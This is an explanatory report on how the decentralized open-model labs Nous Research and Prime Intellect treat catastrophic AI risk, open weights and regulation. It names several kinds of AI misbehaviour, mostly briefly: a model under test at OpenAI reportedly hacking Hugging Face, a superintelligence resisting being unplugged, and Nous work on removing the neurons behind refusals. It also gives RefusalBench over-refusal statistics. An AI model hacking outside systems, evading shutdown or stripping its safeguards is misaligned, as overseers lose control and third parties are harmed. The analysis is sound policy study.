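# How decentralized open-model labs treat catastrophic AI risk and regulation

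## The labs, the technology and the risks in dispute

Decentralized open-model labs are companies and communities that publish AI models for anyone to download and build tools for training such models on computers spread across the world. The best known are two American start-ups, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. They matter more to AI policy than their size suggests, because most plans for governing advanced AI assume that a few large companies train the most capable models in a few large data centres and keep them on their own servers. The labs want to change all of this, and they regard doing so as a contribution to safety. Many researchers who worry about catastrophic risk (the risk that AI causes mass death or comparable harm, up to human extinction) think it would increase that risk.

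### The labs

Nous Research began in 2022, when volunteers who had met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter started making their own versions of published models such as Meta's Llama, according to Schwartz (2025) in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*. Its founders are Karan Malhotra, Jeffrey Quesnelle, Shivani Mitra and a developer who goes by Teknium. Its Hermes models follow the user's instructions where other companies' models would follow the developer's rules, which Nous calls neutral alignment. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, dates the company to 2023 and names Dillon Rolnick as chief executive. Its main product is now Hermes Agent, a free program released in February 2026 that carries out tasks for users, remembers earlier projects and works with whichever model the user picks. Nous also develops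 Psyche, a network for training models on underused hardware, which coordinates the machines through the Solana blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party keeps). Nous says on its website that its mission is open access to intelligence and that ordinary people, not just a "privileged few", should hold powerful AI.

Vincent Weisser, the chief executive, and Johannes Hagemann founded Prime Intellect. In April 2024 they presented a plan to let anyone contribute computing power, money or code to a shared model and own part of the result, as Rowe (2024) reports in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*. A line of models called INTELLECT followed. By July 2026 the company described its aim as an open "stack" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. The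 stack is the full set of software and services needed to train, test and run advanced models. The company sells computing power and a platform called Lab, where customers use reinforcement learning to train models for their own work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Since August 2026 the company has also offered Prime Agent, which writes software and can direct many other agents. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes a swarm of more than 2,000 agents that rewrote the product's code in two weeks.

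Prime Intellect has emphasized ownership throughout. In 2024 the intended owner was a community that would hold a model in common, but in 2026 it is mostly a business that trains a model on its own data and keeps it. Weisser still connects ownership with concentrated power, arguing that access to a model's weights means little while a handful of companies control the infrastructure for improving it, according to AI Engineer's conference profile *Vincent Weisser*.

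Three smaller groups share the programme. Alexander Long founded Pluralis Research because, in words that its investor USV quotes, the properties that define open source "do not exist at the foundation model layer", meaning the large general models on which other products are built. Pluralis calls its answer Protocol Learning, in which many participants jointly train a large model over ordinary internet connections. Gensyn, a London company, is building a network where machine owners sell computation for machine learning and others can check that they did the work. Covenant AI is the group behind Covenant-72B, a language model trained over the internet by participants who could join without anyone's approval.

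These groups belong together because they want powerful models that outsiders can help build, and they give much the same reason for it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe the field's overall goal as collectively owned models that can rival the leading commercial ones and offset the dominance of the largest computing companies. This goal identifies the group better than its practice does. Prime Intellect's training run for its November 2025 model, for example, was not decentralized. *INTELLECT-3* reports that the company used a single cluster of 512 processors and started from GLM-4.5-Air, a model that a Chinese company had already published. The early Hermes models also began as other companies' work, so the labs' output has depended heavily on larger firms' willingness to publish their models.

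### Open weights

A language model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's output. A developer releases open weights when it publishes those numbers, so that anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. Some labs publish more than the weights. With INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect also published the training software, datasets and practice tasks, which lets outsiders repeat and alter the training as well as modify the model.

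The alternative is to keep the weights on the company's own servers and let customers send requests. The company can then watch for abuse, block a user, correct a fault for everybody at once, or withdraw the model. A company can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. It also can't guarantee that the copy will keep refusing dangerous requests, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away or cut them out. Nous Research has published work of this kind on its *Nous Blog*, where its researchers located groups of artificial neurons that produce refusals and showed how to remove them.

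Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many users, unlike downloading one, still takes specialised hardware, which sits mostly in big data centres and costs more than most people can pay. Governments therefore keep some control over open models through this hardware, even after they can no longer control the files.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Distributed training and decentralized training are often confused. In distributed training, an organisation trains one model across several separate computer clusters, and it may own them all. The largest companies already do this because no single site has enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Decentralized training is distributed training on hardware that many independent parties contribute, so no single owner controls all of it. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter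 model that Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained across three continents in late 2024.

The difference is large for a regulator because a company with six data centres is still one company with an address and a legal department, while a network of volunteers may have neither.

Decentralization comes in degrees. Kryś and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which no central entity coordinates the work at all, and they found in 2025 that no training system had fully met it. Training can remain centralized even after the hardware is dispersed, because the machines may all exchange their results through one server, or one organisation may assign the work and decide which machines take part. A full peer-to-peer network would have no such server or organisation. Machines would join without permission, prove through cryptography that they had done their share, and pass updates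 directly to one another. If one dropped out, the rest would reorganise and carry on. The labs present this as a goal. Nous planned to begin by admitting only contributors with access to data centres, as Schwartz reports, although its method also works on consumer hardware.

### How low-communication training works

The technical obstacle is the speed of the connection between machines. In the usual method, each group of processors holds a copy of the model and works through a different share of the data. After every training step, the groups exchange their adjustments so that the copies stay identical. This takes a fraction of a second over special cabling inside one building, but over the internet the processors would spend nearly all their time waiting.

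Low-communication training makes the exchanges rare. The best-known version is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023 and Prime Intellect rebuilt as open software the following year. It runs in rounds:

1. Every site starts from the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for many steps, often hundreds.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved from the common starting point, and sends only that.
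4. The network averages these movements, applies the average to the common model and sends the result to every site. The next round begins.

If k sites start from parameters θ and site i ends the round at θᵢ, the simplest form of the new common model is θ + (1/k) Σ(θᵢ − θ), which is the average of the k copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each update also carries forward part of the direction of earlier rounds. Averaging works because the copies began at the same point and have not drifted far apart. If the sites train alone for too long, the copies diverge and their average gets worse, which limits how rarely the sites can exchange updates.

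Kryś and colleagues say that communication falls by up to a factor of 500 in many cases, and note that the machines training INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. DisTrO, the method from Nous, addresses the same bottleneck by reducing how much data the machines send each other.

Training with these methods is still expensive. The sites together do roughly as much arithmetic as before, and in DiLoCo each site needs enough hardware to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out an ordinary home computer once models get large. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can use the same methods. The researchers also found that the early models from decentralized runs scored below others of similar size.

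### Three dangers

People who argue about whether open models are "safe" are often talking about different dangers.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. The danger comes from the user, and the AI may work exactly as its makers intended. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and nobody can stop them, which can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Power concentration is the gathering of decisive economic, political or military power in a few hands through control of advanced AI. In this case the AI works and follows instructions, and the danger comes from the people who control it.

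Nous and Prime Intellect emphasize power concentration above other risks. Nous includes it in its mission statement, and Prime Intellect ends its INTELLECT-3 announcement by objecting to dependence on "companies that explicitly want to win and own it all". Among their critics, specialists in biological and computer security usually emphasize misuse, because anyone can obtain published weights, including the few people who would abuse them. Researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the ends their makers intend, mostly emphasize loss of control. Kryś and colleagues describe an argument that covers both risks: society should keep the option of shutting down a model that turns out to be misaligned or is being misused, and a truly decentralized network might have no obvious place to do so. They credit people in the decentralized AI community with recognising this "no off-switch"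 problem, but say there is no clear solution so far.

The order matters because the natural remedies conflict. The simplest way to prevent misuse is to keep a dangerous model from most people, but that leaves it with the company that made it, and the simplest way to prevent a monopoly is to hand out copies. Neither remedy suits loss of control well. A system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever owns it, and having more developers at the frontier creates more chances for one of them to make a mistake, though a supporter of openness would reply that more outsiders can also look for faults. People outside the labs also worry about concentrated power. Kryś and colleagues list protection against the disempowerment of individuals and nations among the possible benefits of decentralization, but decline to judge whether decentralization is good overall.

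Much of the argument about misuse concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what was already possible with existing models, search engines and books. A model that recites a textbook passage on growing bacteria adds almost none, but one that can work out why a beginner's culture keeps dying might add a good deal, even if every fact it uses is already in print. Kryś and colleagues want governments to judge decentralized AI by its marginal risk, and suggest that intervention may be unnecessary if it stays well behind the frontier and defences can keep up. However, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking reckless.

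### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a developer. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.

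Legislators would presumably have preferred to measure danger directly, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and the results of testing a finished model depend on how hard the testers try. A developer can estimate the computation used in training before it begins, from the size of the model and the amount of text. Kryś and colleagues explain that computation is also a rough proxy for capability, so a threshold should apply the rules to the riskiest models and spare small developers. A computation threshold is also practical to enforce, because large data centres are easy to detect and few organisations own them. Overseeing AI through chips and data centres is called compute governance.

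The proxy is loose. Better methods get more capability out of the same computation, and a developer can split a training run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a modest job. Low-communication training makes such splitting easier, which is why a technique for coping with slow internet connections now matters to lawmakers.

### What counts as a lab's position

The labs have not set out their views on catastrophic risk in one place. The evidence comes from company essays and announcements, technical reports, interviews and signed letters. A technical report is good evidence of how a lab trained a model, but not of what its leaders fear. A signed letter shows that someone accepted a shared text, perhaps with reservations. In an interview, a founder may be thinking aloud. When Malhotra told Schwartz that the ideals of open source and of cryptocurrency were "extremely aligned",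 he was giving his own view, which is not necessarily Nous's position.

Prime Intellect's July 2026 announcement names superintelligence as the goal but does not discuss catastrophic risk. This omission is weak evidence of indifference, because the post is meant to attract customers and staff, and companies seldom use such posts to discuss how their products could cause deaths. Evidence of the founders' views has to come from places where they addressed the question.

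## Nous Research: neutral tools and safety through openness

Nous Research's fullest statement of its views on risk is *Open Source AI Ethics*, an unsigned essay also titled "From Black Box to Glass House". It mentions a news report from July 2024 and asks readers how they would feel about Trump or Harris controlling powerful AI, which dates it to shortly before the American election that November. Its conclusion is narrower than its tone suggests. Nous accepts that companies may keep their models closed, and even thanks them for their work, but it objects to rules that would outlaw open models or require a licence to build AI.

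Six claims carry the argument:

- Closed models leak anyway.
- Rules restrain only people who obey rules.
- Public access teaches people to recognise abuse.
- Outsiders who can inspect a system find its faults.
- Dangerous knowledge is already in books and search engines.
- No politician or company should hold exclusive control of something so powerful.

These claims are largely independent, so the case could still hold if one or two of them were wrong. The claims about leaks and lawbreakers are the weakest, and the claim about exclusive control is the strongest.

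### Leaks and lawbreakers

Nous Research holds that there is "no such thing as closed source, only degrees of openness". Most of its evidence concerns ordinary computer security. It says that over 90% of Fortune 100 companies have had breaches of sensitive data and that American federal agencies reported 32,000 cybersecurity breaches in 2023. It also gives three examples from AI companies: a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, Anthropic had to notify customers of a data leak, and someone leaked Mistral's closed model Miqu 70B. Only the Mistral leak involved a model's weights, so the examples are weak evidence that the weights of the best models usually become public.

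Even if weights sometimes leak, a thief may keep them secret, while a release gives them to everybody on the same day. If a model has a one in five chance of leaking each year, keeping it secret still gives other people a four in five chance of having a full year to repair vulnerable software or prepare for new kinds of attack. The likelihood of leaks is a reason to guard weights better, or to avoid training a model that would be too dangerous if it leaked. It supports releasing everything only if security can't be improved and delay has no value.

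Nous could make a better argument based on theft. The spy agencies of rich states are the most able to steal model weights. If they succeed, a hostile government has the model, while the independent researchers and small companies who might prepare defences do not. This is a serious argument for wide access to any model that a capable spy agency has probably already copied. It is weaker when the concern is criminals and terrorists, because a spy agency has little reason to share a stolen model with them.

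The argument that criminals ignore rules would also count against laws on explosives, which still make explosives harder to get because manufacturers obey them. A rule about releasing models would likewise apply to the developer, which has an office, staff and investors. A criminal who can't train an advanced model depends on some developer having published one. Nous is right that "unaligned AI" doesn't care about rules either, but the rules would apply to the people building it.

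Foreign developers are a harder problem. American law does not bind a Chinese lab, and if that lab publishes an equally capable model, restricting American releases prevents little harm. Prime Intellect's use of a Chinese model for INTELLECT-3 shows that this worry is realistic. But Nous also warns about foreign adversaries "accelerating past us", which is hard to reconcile with its programme of open releases, since those adversaries can download whatever an American lab publishes.

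Nous also argues that bureaucrats shouldn't regulate open-source AI until technologists can define it. It notes that the Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open software, had spent over two years on a definition and had not finished. This objection would be fair against a law that depended on the term, but a law about training computation, or about helping someone build a weapon, doesn't need the definition.

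### What access teaches

Nous Research argues that access protects people, using a hypothetical 2012 in which only Adobe and a few motivated groups had the professional version of Photoshop. Fewer people would then have learned to distrust altered images, it says, and someone could have used a doctored photograph to frame anyone for a crime.

The Photoshop example applies to abuses that fail once the victim recognises them, such as faked pictures, cloned voices and fraudulent emails. It does not extend to pathogens, because knowing that someone could engineer a virus does not make anyone immune to it. Even with Photoshop, most people probably learned about faked pictures from seeing them and hearing about them, without owning the program.

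The best reply on Nous's behalf is that defenders need practice as well as awareness. With an open model, a hospital's technical staff can search their own systems for weaknesses without asking a vendor for permission. How much this helps depends on the kind of attack, because a programmer can often repair software in days, but developing a vaccine takes far longer.

Nous also argues that open inspection helps people learn how to make AI safer. It says that Linux developers fix vulnerabilities more than 50% faster than their closed-source peers, and expects similar scrutiny to improve AI safety. Even if that figure is right, model weights are harder to inspect than source code. People write source code for others to read, so a programmer can find a faulty line, change it and explain the change. Weights are numbers produced by training, and reading them does not show how the model will respond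 to a question about nerve agents. Testers find most such faults by trying prompts, which customers of a closed model can also do. Having the weights does allow experiments that a company would block and studies of the model's internal workings. Nous could not have done its own work on the artificial neurons behind refusals without them.

The comparison with Linux is weakest on fixing flaws. Linux users install a security fix because the flaw endangers them, but a model that gives too much help to a poisoner endangers other people, and the poisoner has every reason to keep the old copy.

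Nous has a stronger argument when it says that without access to weights, progress on safety is at the discretion of "two or three corporations". A company that chooses its own inspectors can choose lenient ones, which is a good reason to give weights to people the company did not pick. However, letting universities and public institutes hold the weights under conditions would keep much of the research benefit without giving the model to everyone. Nous could object that someone must then decide who counts as a researcher, and that volunteers who met on Discord, as its founders did, would probably not have qualified.

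### Cookbooks and hammers

On biological weapons, Nous Research compares language models to celebrity cookbooks, which have not turned their readers into Michelin-starred chefs. The comparison has some merit, because written instructions leave out most of the skill. But unlike a cookbook, a model can sometimes look at a photograph of a failed attempt and explain what went wrong, and later experiments have tried to measure how much such help adds. Nous was also writing about "today's AI" in 2024, so its claim could have been true then but no longer be true.

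The claim fits poorly with the essay's opening, where Nous warns that fear-based rules may prevent a cure for cancer. AI that could speed up cancer research would have to do more than a library does, and it would probably help malicious biologists as well as well-meaning ones. The best reply is that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory practice, and governments can control some of these whichever model the attacker uses.

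Nous then argues that tools in general are neutral, since the same hammer can serve a carpenter or a murderer. The comparison is reasonable for a model that only returns text, since nothing happens until a person acts on it. With an AI agent, however, the user supplies a goal and the system chooses the steps, some of which the user may not foresee or even see. The user may still be responsible, but the agent can cause harm that nobody wanted. In September 2026, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* gave the example of a model under test at OpenAI that hacked the company Hugging Face. The essay's reference to "unaligned AI" also implies that some AI would not be a neutral tool.

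In August 2024, the *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) gave a more careful version of the neutral-tool view. It said that language models have "very limited direct agency" and that people give them agency by building systems around them. It argued that guardrails therefore belong in those systems, because putting them in the model cuts off lines of thought in advance. The argument has some merit, since a model can't send email without access to an email account.

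By 2026, however, Nous was also building the system around its models. The product page, Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, advertises persistent memory, scheduled work and skills that the agent creates for itself. The Decoder's *Nous Research releases Hermes Desktop, an open-source AI agent for every platform* adds that the agent can delegate to sub-agents, which can run commands on a computer through their own terminals. By the reasoning of the Hermes 3 report, guardrails should be in this surrounding system. The Decoder lists five options for sandboxed execution, which limits what the agent's commands can reach. Sandboxing can protect a careful user from the agent's mistakes, but it does little about a malicious user, who can choose a permissive setting or rewrite the published code.

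### Exclusive control

Nous Research asks left-leaning readers whether Trump should license machine intelligence, and right-leaning readers whether Harris should decide what counts as misinformation. Power can change hands every four years, so even a reader who trusts the present government should think about the next one. This argument doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, and it applies to companies too. In a March 2025 podcast interview, *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* (2025), Nous's co-founder objected to any plan that relies on one trustworthy person being in charge, because that person might die suddenly or turn out not to be good.

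Some of the people most worried about losing control of AI accept this premise. CBS News quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He wrote that even if the companies control superintelligence, they will have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". Kokotajlo concludes that the present course must not continue, while Nous concludes that everyone should have the technology.

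Several competing companies, answerable to courts and outside auditors, would also prevent a monopoly, though less completely than publishing weights would. Nous's best answer is that a government can dismantle such arrangements, but nobody can take back a file that millions of people have downloaded. This is true, but it also means that a mistaken release is permanent. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether a lasting monopoly or a disastrous, irreversible release is more likely, which the essay does not try to estimate.

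### User-controlled alignment in the Hermes models

Developers commonly train chat models to refuse some requests. For Hermes 3, Teknium and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 390 million tokens of instructions and answers. They removed refusals from this data, so the model had few examples to imitate. The Hermes 3 report summarizes the philosophy as "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime." The team also trained the model to closely follow its system prompt, a standing instruction placed before a conversation that sets the model's role and behavior. The largest Hermes 3 model is so sensitive to this prompt that it does not necessarily act as a helpful assistant when the prompt is empty.

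Quesnelle wants users to decide even a model's values and personality, according to TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, an undated summary of a podcast interview. In practice, whoever writes Hermes's system prompt has this control. People who run their own copy can write the prompt themselves, but on a business's website the business usually writes it, and its customers have no more control than they would over any other chatbot.

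The word "neutral" describes only how the model treats the person instructing it. A model that writes a harassment campaign as readily as a birthday message is hardly neutral towards the target of the harassment.

The design responds to a real complaint about other companies' models, which *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, August 2025) calls "policy rigidity." In clearly fictional scenes, Hermes 4 tended to stay in character, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 often stopped to remind the user that they were AI or reworked the answer to fit safety rules.

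The team also told the models not to flatter the user. Most became less polite on the surface but reasoned as before, while Hermes 4's written reasoning included an explicit aim of making the exchange less deferential. When the team changed the label that marks the model's turn from "assistant" to "me" and added a suitable system prompt, Hermes 4 often wrote as a peer and made fewer disclaimers. These are the developer's own observations, reported without counts, so they are weak evidence of how often such shifts happen. If they are typical, Hermes is unusually easy to reshape, which is useful for both writing fiction and committing fraud.

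### RefusalBench

Nous built a test called RefusalBench to measure how often models refuse requests. Teknium and colleagues identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether each response is a refusal.

A model raises its score by answering in 29 categories and by refusing in the other three, which are harm specific to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The main comparison averages five runs. Some models appear below with "reasoning" on or off, which indicates whether they write out their working before answering.

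| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B, reasoning | Nous Research | 74.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning | Nous Research | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, no reasoning | Nous Research | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | Alibaba | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 17.0 |
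| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 4.8 |

Llama 3.1 405B is the most informative comparison because Nous built its largest Hermes 4 model from the same family. Hermes 4 405B scored twice as high as Llama without reasoning and higher still with it, but it fell more than 40 points short of a perfect score. The investment firm a16z called the Hermes models "guardrail-free" in its introduction to a podcast with Peng, Quesnelle and Midha (2024), *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models*. That would be an overstatement for Hermes 4. Some of its refusals may come from Llama, or from the models that helped write its training examples. One of these was DeepSeek R1, whose May 2025 version scored only 16.7.

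The scores are hard to interpret. If the prompts are spread evenly, the three categories where Nous favours refusal contain about 9% of them. A model that refused everything would score about 9, and one that refused nothing would score about 91. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored below 9. Either those three categories contain fewer prompts than average, or the models gave some responses in them that the judge did not count as refusals. The second explanation is plausible for suicide, where a good response might express concern and offer a helpline number. RefusalBench measures refusals rather than harm, so a model can also raise its score by answering a dangerous question with useless generalities.

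Nous's three exceptions all concern harm to particular vulnerable people. None covers mass harm, such as biological weapons or attacks on power grids, so if the other 29 categories include such requests, a model loses points by refusing them. This is consistent with the essay's argument that information about weapons is available anyway. But the exceptions fit poorly with the idea that guardrails belong outside the model, since Nous counts refusal as the better result in these three areas. A single overall score does not show how often Hermes 4 refused in those areas.

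### What the founders have said about losing control

Quesnelle has addressed the question most fully. In the March 2025 interview he said that within two to three years, models would very likely have "full agency" and reason better than the best humans about code and other subjects. He opposes central control even though he expects AI to become this powerful. He allowed that there might be an argument for never having built AI, but called it moot because "the cat's out of the bag." He said that models run on matrix multiplication and nobody can control arithmetic. In his view, society can therefore either lock the technology up with one group and hope that the group is benevolent, or give everyone access, as America did with firearms. He asked whether everyone should then have atomic bombs and replied, "I don't know", adding that bombs need physical materials that governments can control.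 He described equal access through a decentralized system as "our safety line", and wanted that system to exist "nowhere" so that nobody could shut it down.

His own account of Nous's history weakens the argument that AI is uncontrollable. He explained that the company's obstacle in training large models had been getting and coordinating GPUs, the processors used for AI, rather than data. He complained that the special cables alone cost about $1,000 a foot. Processors and cables are physical goods, so a government can track them in a way it can't track arithmetic.

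Nous is trying to loosen this constraint, which still partly limits the spread of AI. Its training method borrows the mathematics of JPEG image compression. Each machine converts its proposed changes to the model into frequency components and sends only the largest, which Quesnelle said cuts the data a thousandfold.

For the near term, Quesnelle proposed a "dog rule", under which people who deploy an AI are responsible for what it does, just as you are responsible if your dog bites somebody. This is a legal duty, so he does not oppose all regulation. The rule could work well for ordinary harm, where a court can find the owner and the owner can pay. But someone whose AI kills thousands of people can't compensate them, and a network designed to have no fixed location would make the responsible people harder to find. A lab that only publishes weights might also escape the rule, depending on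 who counts as having deployed the model.

On superintelligence he said he was "still undecided". As a devout Catholic he believes that everything will ultimately be all right, and he said he would be more concerned if he were a pure materialist. He gave the standard argument for concern, that a system smarter than any human at everything would foresee and try to prevent any attempt to unplug it. But he distrusted attempts to design safe goals from the top down, because a slightly wrong instruction could produce disaster, as in stories about genies. He said he kept working on AI because the technology exists and all anyone can do is try to improve the world as it is.

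This is more candid than most company statements on the subject, but it leaves a gap in Nous's case. The comparison with firearms relies on people deterring one another, which does not restrain an AI system that nobody controls. A supporter could answer that many rival AI systems would restrain each other, but this assumes that most of them remain under their owners' control.

The transcript seems to mislabel the speakers in places, so the source of two remarks under Quesnelle's name is uncertain. The first is a joke that if AI turns everything into paperclips, nobody will notice, so who cares. The order of the conversation suggests that the host made it. The second is a useful illustration of loss of control. The speaker imagines training a model to gain a million Twitter followers and asks whether it would do so by becoming a social media sensation or president of the United States. Whoever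 said it, the example shows why a system that pursues a measurable goal is unlike a hammer.

Elsewhere Quesnelle has emphasized the risk of concentrated power. TWiT reports him suggesting that rogue superintelligence is a smaller threat than a tiny elite controlling what billions of people see and hear. TWiT labels this summary AI-generated and human-reviewed, so the wording may not be his. The financial media company Real Vision says in undated notes for another interview that he thinks nothing can stop the AI race and that he wants to keep nation-states from controlling AI through a few companies.

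Karan Malhotra has made no known public statement about extinction or loss of control. When he told Schwartz in April 2025 that cryptocurrency technology lets Nous train models "in a safe way", he was talking about contributors who might sabotage the training with bad data. Teknium has made no known personal statement about extinction either. The nearest evidence is the August 2024 Hermes 3 report, on which he was lead author, but its claim about limited agency concerns where to put guardrails.

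None of the three is known to have made a statement in 2026 about catastrophic risk, or about whether Hermes Agent could contribute to it. They may have discussed it on Discord or social media, where the company does much of its communication. Nous did change its mission statement. In December 2025 it still promised to support the "unrestricted availability and use" of open models, while the newer version has the phrase "open access to intelligence". That change is too small to show a shift on safety. Quesnelle's forecast of models with full agency is for 2027 or 2028.

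## Prime Intellect: superintelligence soon, answered by wide access and defence

Nous Research mainly defends open models as neutral tools that do little until somebody uses them. Prime Intellect's founders, Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann, instead expect superintelligence and ask who will have it. They give their fullest account in *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, an early 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The machine-made transcript has errors, such as "superintendent" where Hagemann probably said "superintelligence", so it is more reliable for their views than for their exact words.

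### Superintelligence within a decade

Weisser thought superintelligence would probably arrive within the next decade. He had found such forecasts plausible since reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he put a high probability on the scenarios that leaders of the largest AI companies describe. He expected superhuman coding and mathematics first, then slower progress on problems that are hard to simulate, such as curing every disease. He also thought unreliability would delay deployment, since nobody wants, for example, an investment agent that loses all their money 1% of the time.

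The point about reliability is mildly reassuring about accidents, since customers will avoid systems that visibly fail. It is less reassuring about misuse, because someone attacking a thousand companies can tolerate many failures.

Hagemann considered a world with only one superintelligence the most dangerous outcome. For Weisser, it was a very powerful AI available only to big states, technology giants and a few individuals. Both want everyone to have access to such AI, so that no person or institution can dominate the rest. Weisser compared the result to a founder who employs people far more intelligent than himself in their specialities. He also described large companies and states as a kind of superintelligence that democracy and markets already steer.

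But a founder can fire an employee, employees need wages and must obey the law, and no employee is better than the founder at everything. A system that surpassed people at planning and persuasion as well as engineering might be harder to manage. Weisser said only that humanity would "hopefully" stay on top.

He uses Bostrom selectively. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is best known for the argument that a superintelligent system might pursue goals of its own and resist correction. If that is right, handing out copies would not spread power among people, because the owners would not control their copies. The founders' plan works only if alignment is easy or somebody solves it first.

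### What Weisser said about extinction

Labenz asked Weisser whether he had a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Weisser thought the concept unhelpful and even dangerous. He had met too many people who said 20% because somebody else had, and who could not explain the number when asked. He also blamed utilitarian philosophy for encouraging people to base policy on confident claims about an unknowable future.

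The complaint about borrowed numbers is fair, but Weisser also said that good outcomes are more likely over shorter periods, which is an estimate of p(doom) without a figure. Labenz's own answer was 5 to 95%, a range wide enough that it is still a reason for caution. He meant that nobody had given him a convincing reason either to stop worrying or to give up.

Labenz then set the number aside and asked whether worrying about things getting out of control was misplaced. Weisser replied that the Industrial Revolution and the internet had also brought upheaval but had been worth it. He thought a world government set up to prevent extinction would probably be more dangerous than the "sci fi scenarios" it was meant to prevent. His biggest worry was that people would lose their autonomy, either by putting their lives on autopilot with AI or by surrendering their freedom to the state. He added that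 large AI companies had co-opted many safety campaigners for their own ends.

This does not really answer the question. People survived the mistakes of the Industrial Revolution and could correct them later, but they could not correct a mistake that caused extinction. Labenz had not proposed a world government, either. Weisser did not say that extinction was impossible or explain why loss of control was unlikely.

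The worry about autopilot is more relevant to catastrophic AI risk than he seems to have noticed. People could lose control of AI without any rebellion, by delegating one decision after another until they no longer direct much. Wide access would not obviously prevent this and might speed it up, since a company whose competitors have all delegated their decisions to AI has a strong reason to do the same.

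Weisser did support more funding for superalignment, the study of how to align systems smarter than people, but he said that money for policy work tends to have unintended results. He did not say what developers should do if superintelligence arrives before that research succeeds.

### The answer to misuse

When Labenz asked what society should expect of a responsible frontier developer, Weisser gave most of his case on misuse:

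- Most people use cars and the internet lawfully and will use AI lawfully too, so governments should concentrate on the few who don't.
- Nobody can defend against an attacker's advanced AI, in computer security or biology, without having one.
- Everyone can test an open model. People find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and then build defences against them.
- A society that relies on AI for healthcare and education ought to be able to check how it works.

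He concluded that the world would be much safer if all frontier models were open, and that closed models should face stricter regulation than open ones. He said the makers of closed models should at least let outside examiners study the code in depth.

The argument about lawful users works for ordinary crime, where the damage depends on how many people offend, but it is weaker for catastrophic risk. If 100 million people have a model and one in ten million of them wants to cause mass death, that is ten people. The risk then depends on whether the model enables any of them to do it, and everyone else's good behaviour does little to reduce that risk.

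The claim that defenders need equal systems is strongest in computer security, where both sides search the same software for the same flaws. The claim follows d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive technologies ahead of offensive ones. But "equal" can mean equal access to the best model or enough capability to defend, and these call for different policies. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes giving advanced biological AI to vetted institutions that work in the public interest, so many defenders would have it without it being available to everyone. Weisser would probably object that OpenAI would be choosing the defenders, which is the kind of power he does not want it to have.

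Weisser's case for stricter rules on closed models is partly right. A hospital that depends on a closed model has a greater need for an outside audit because its own staff can't inspect the model. But an open release is permanent, so it would be sensible to require more inspection of closed models and more testing of open ones before release. His suggestion of outside examiners would also provide much of the scrutiny he wants without anyone publishing the weights.

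### The host's objections

Labenz was sympathetic. He had tested closed models for their makers with very limited access and wanted researchers to have more. But he doubted that "open source" described model weights well, because having the weights makes a model only somewhat less of a black box. He was a small investor in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of open models, and he said nobody was close to being able to certify that a Llama model would not do bad things.

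Weisser gave a partial answer later in the conversation. Reasoning models such as R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write out their working before they answer. OpenAI hid the working of its comparable models, but users of R1 can read R1's working, remove particular lines of reasoning and add safety checks. He admitted that the working sometimes switches into Chinese or includes fragments nobody understands. This access is an advantage of openness, but it helps only to the extent that the written working reflects how the model reached its answer.

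Labenz's second objection was that nobody can take back published weights. He again used R1 as his example. DeepSeek had greatly improved the reasoning of medium-sized models published by other companies by training them further. Labenz thought the models' original developers would not have predicted such a large gain. A model can therefore seem harmless at release and become dangerous when somebody discovers a better training method. Labenz thought society had been protected so far mostly because the available models were weak.

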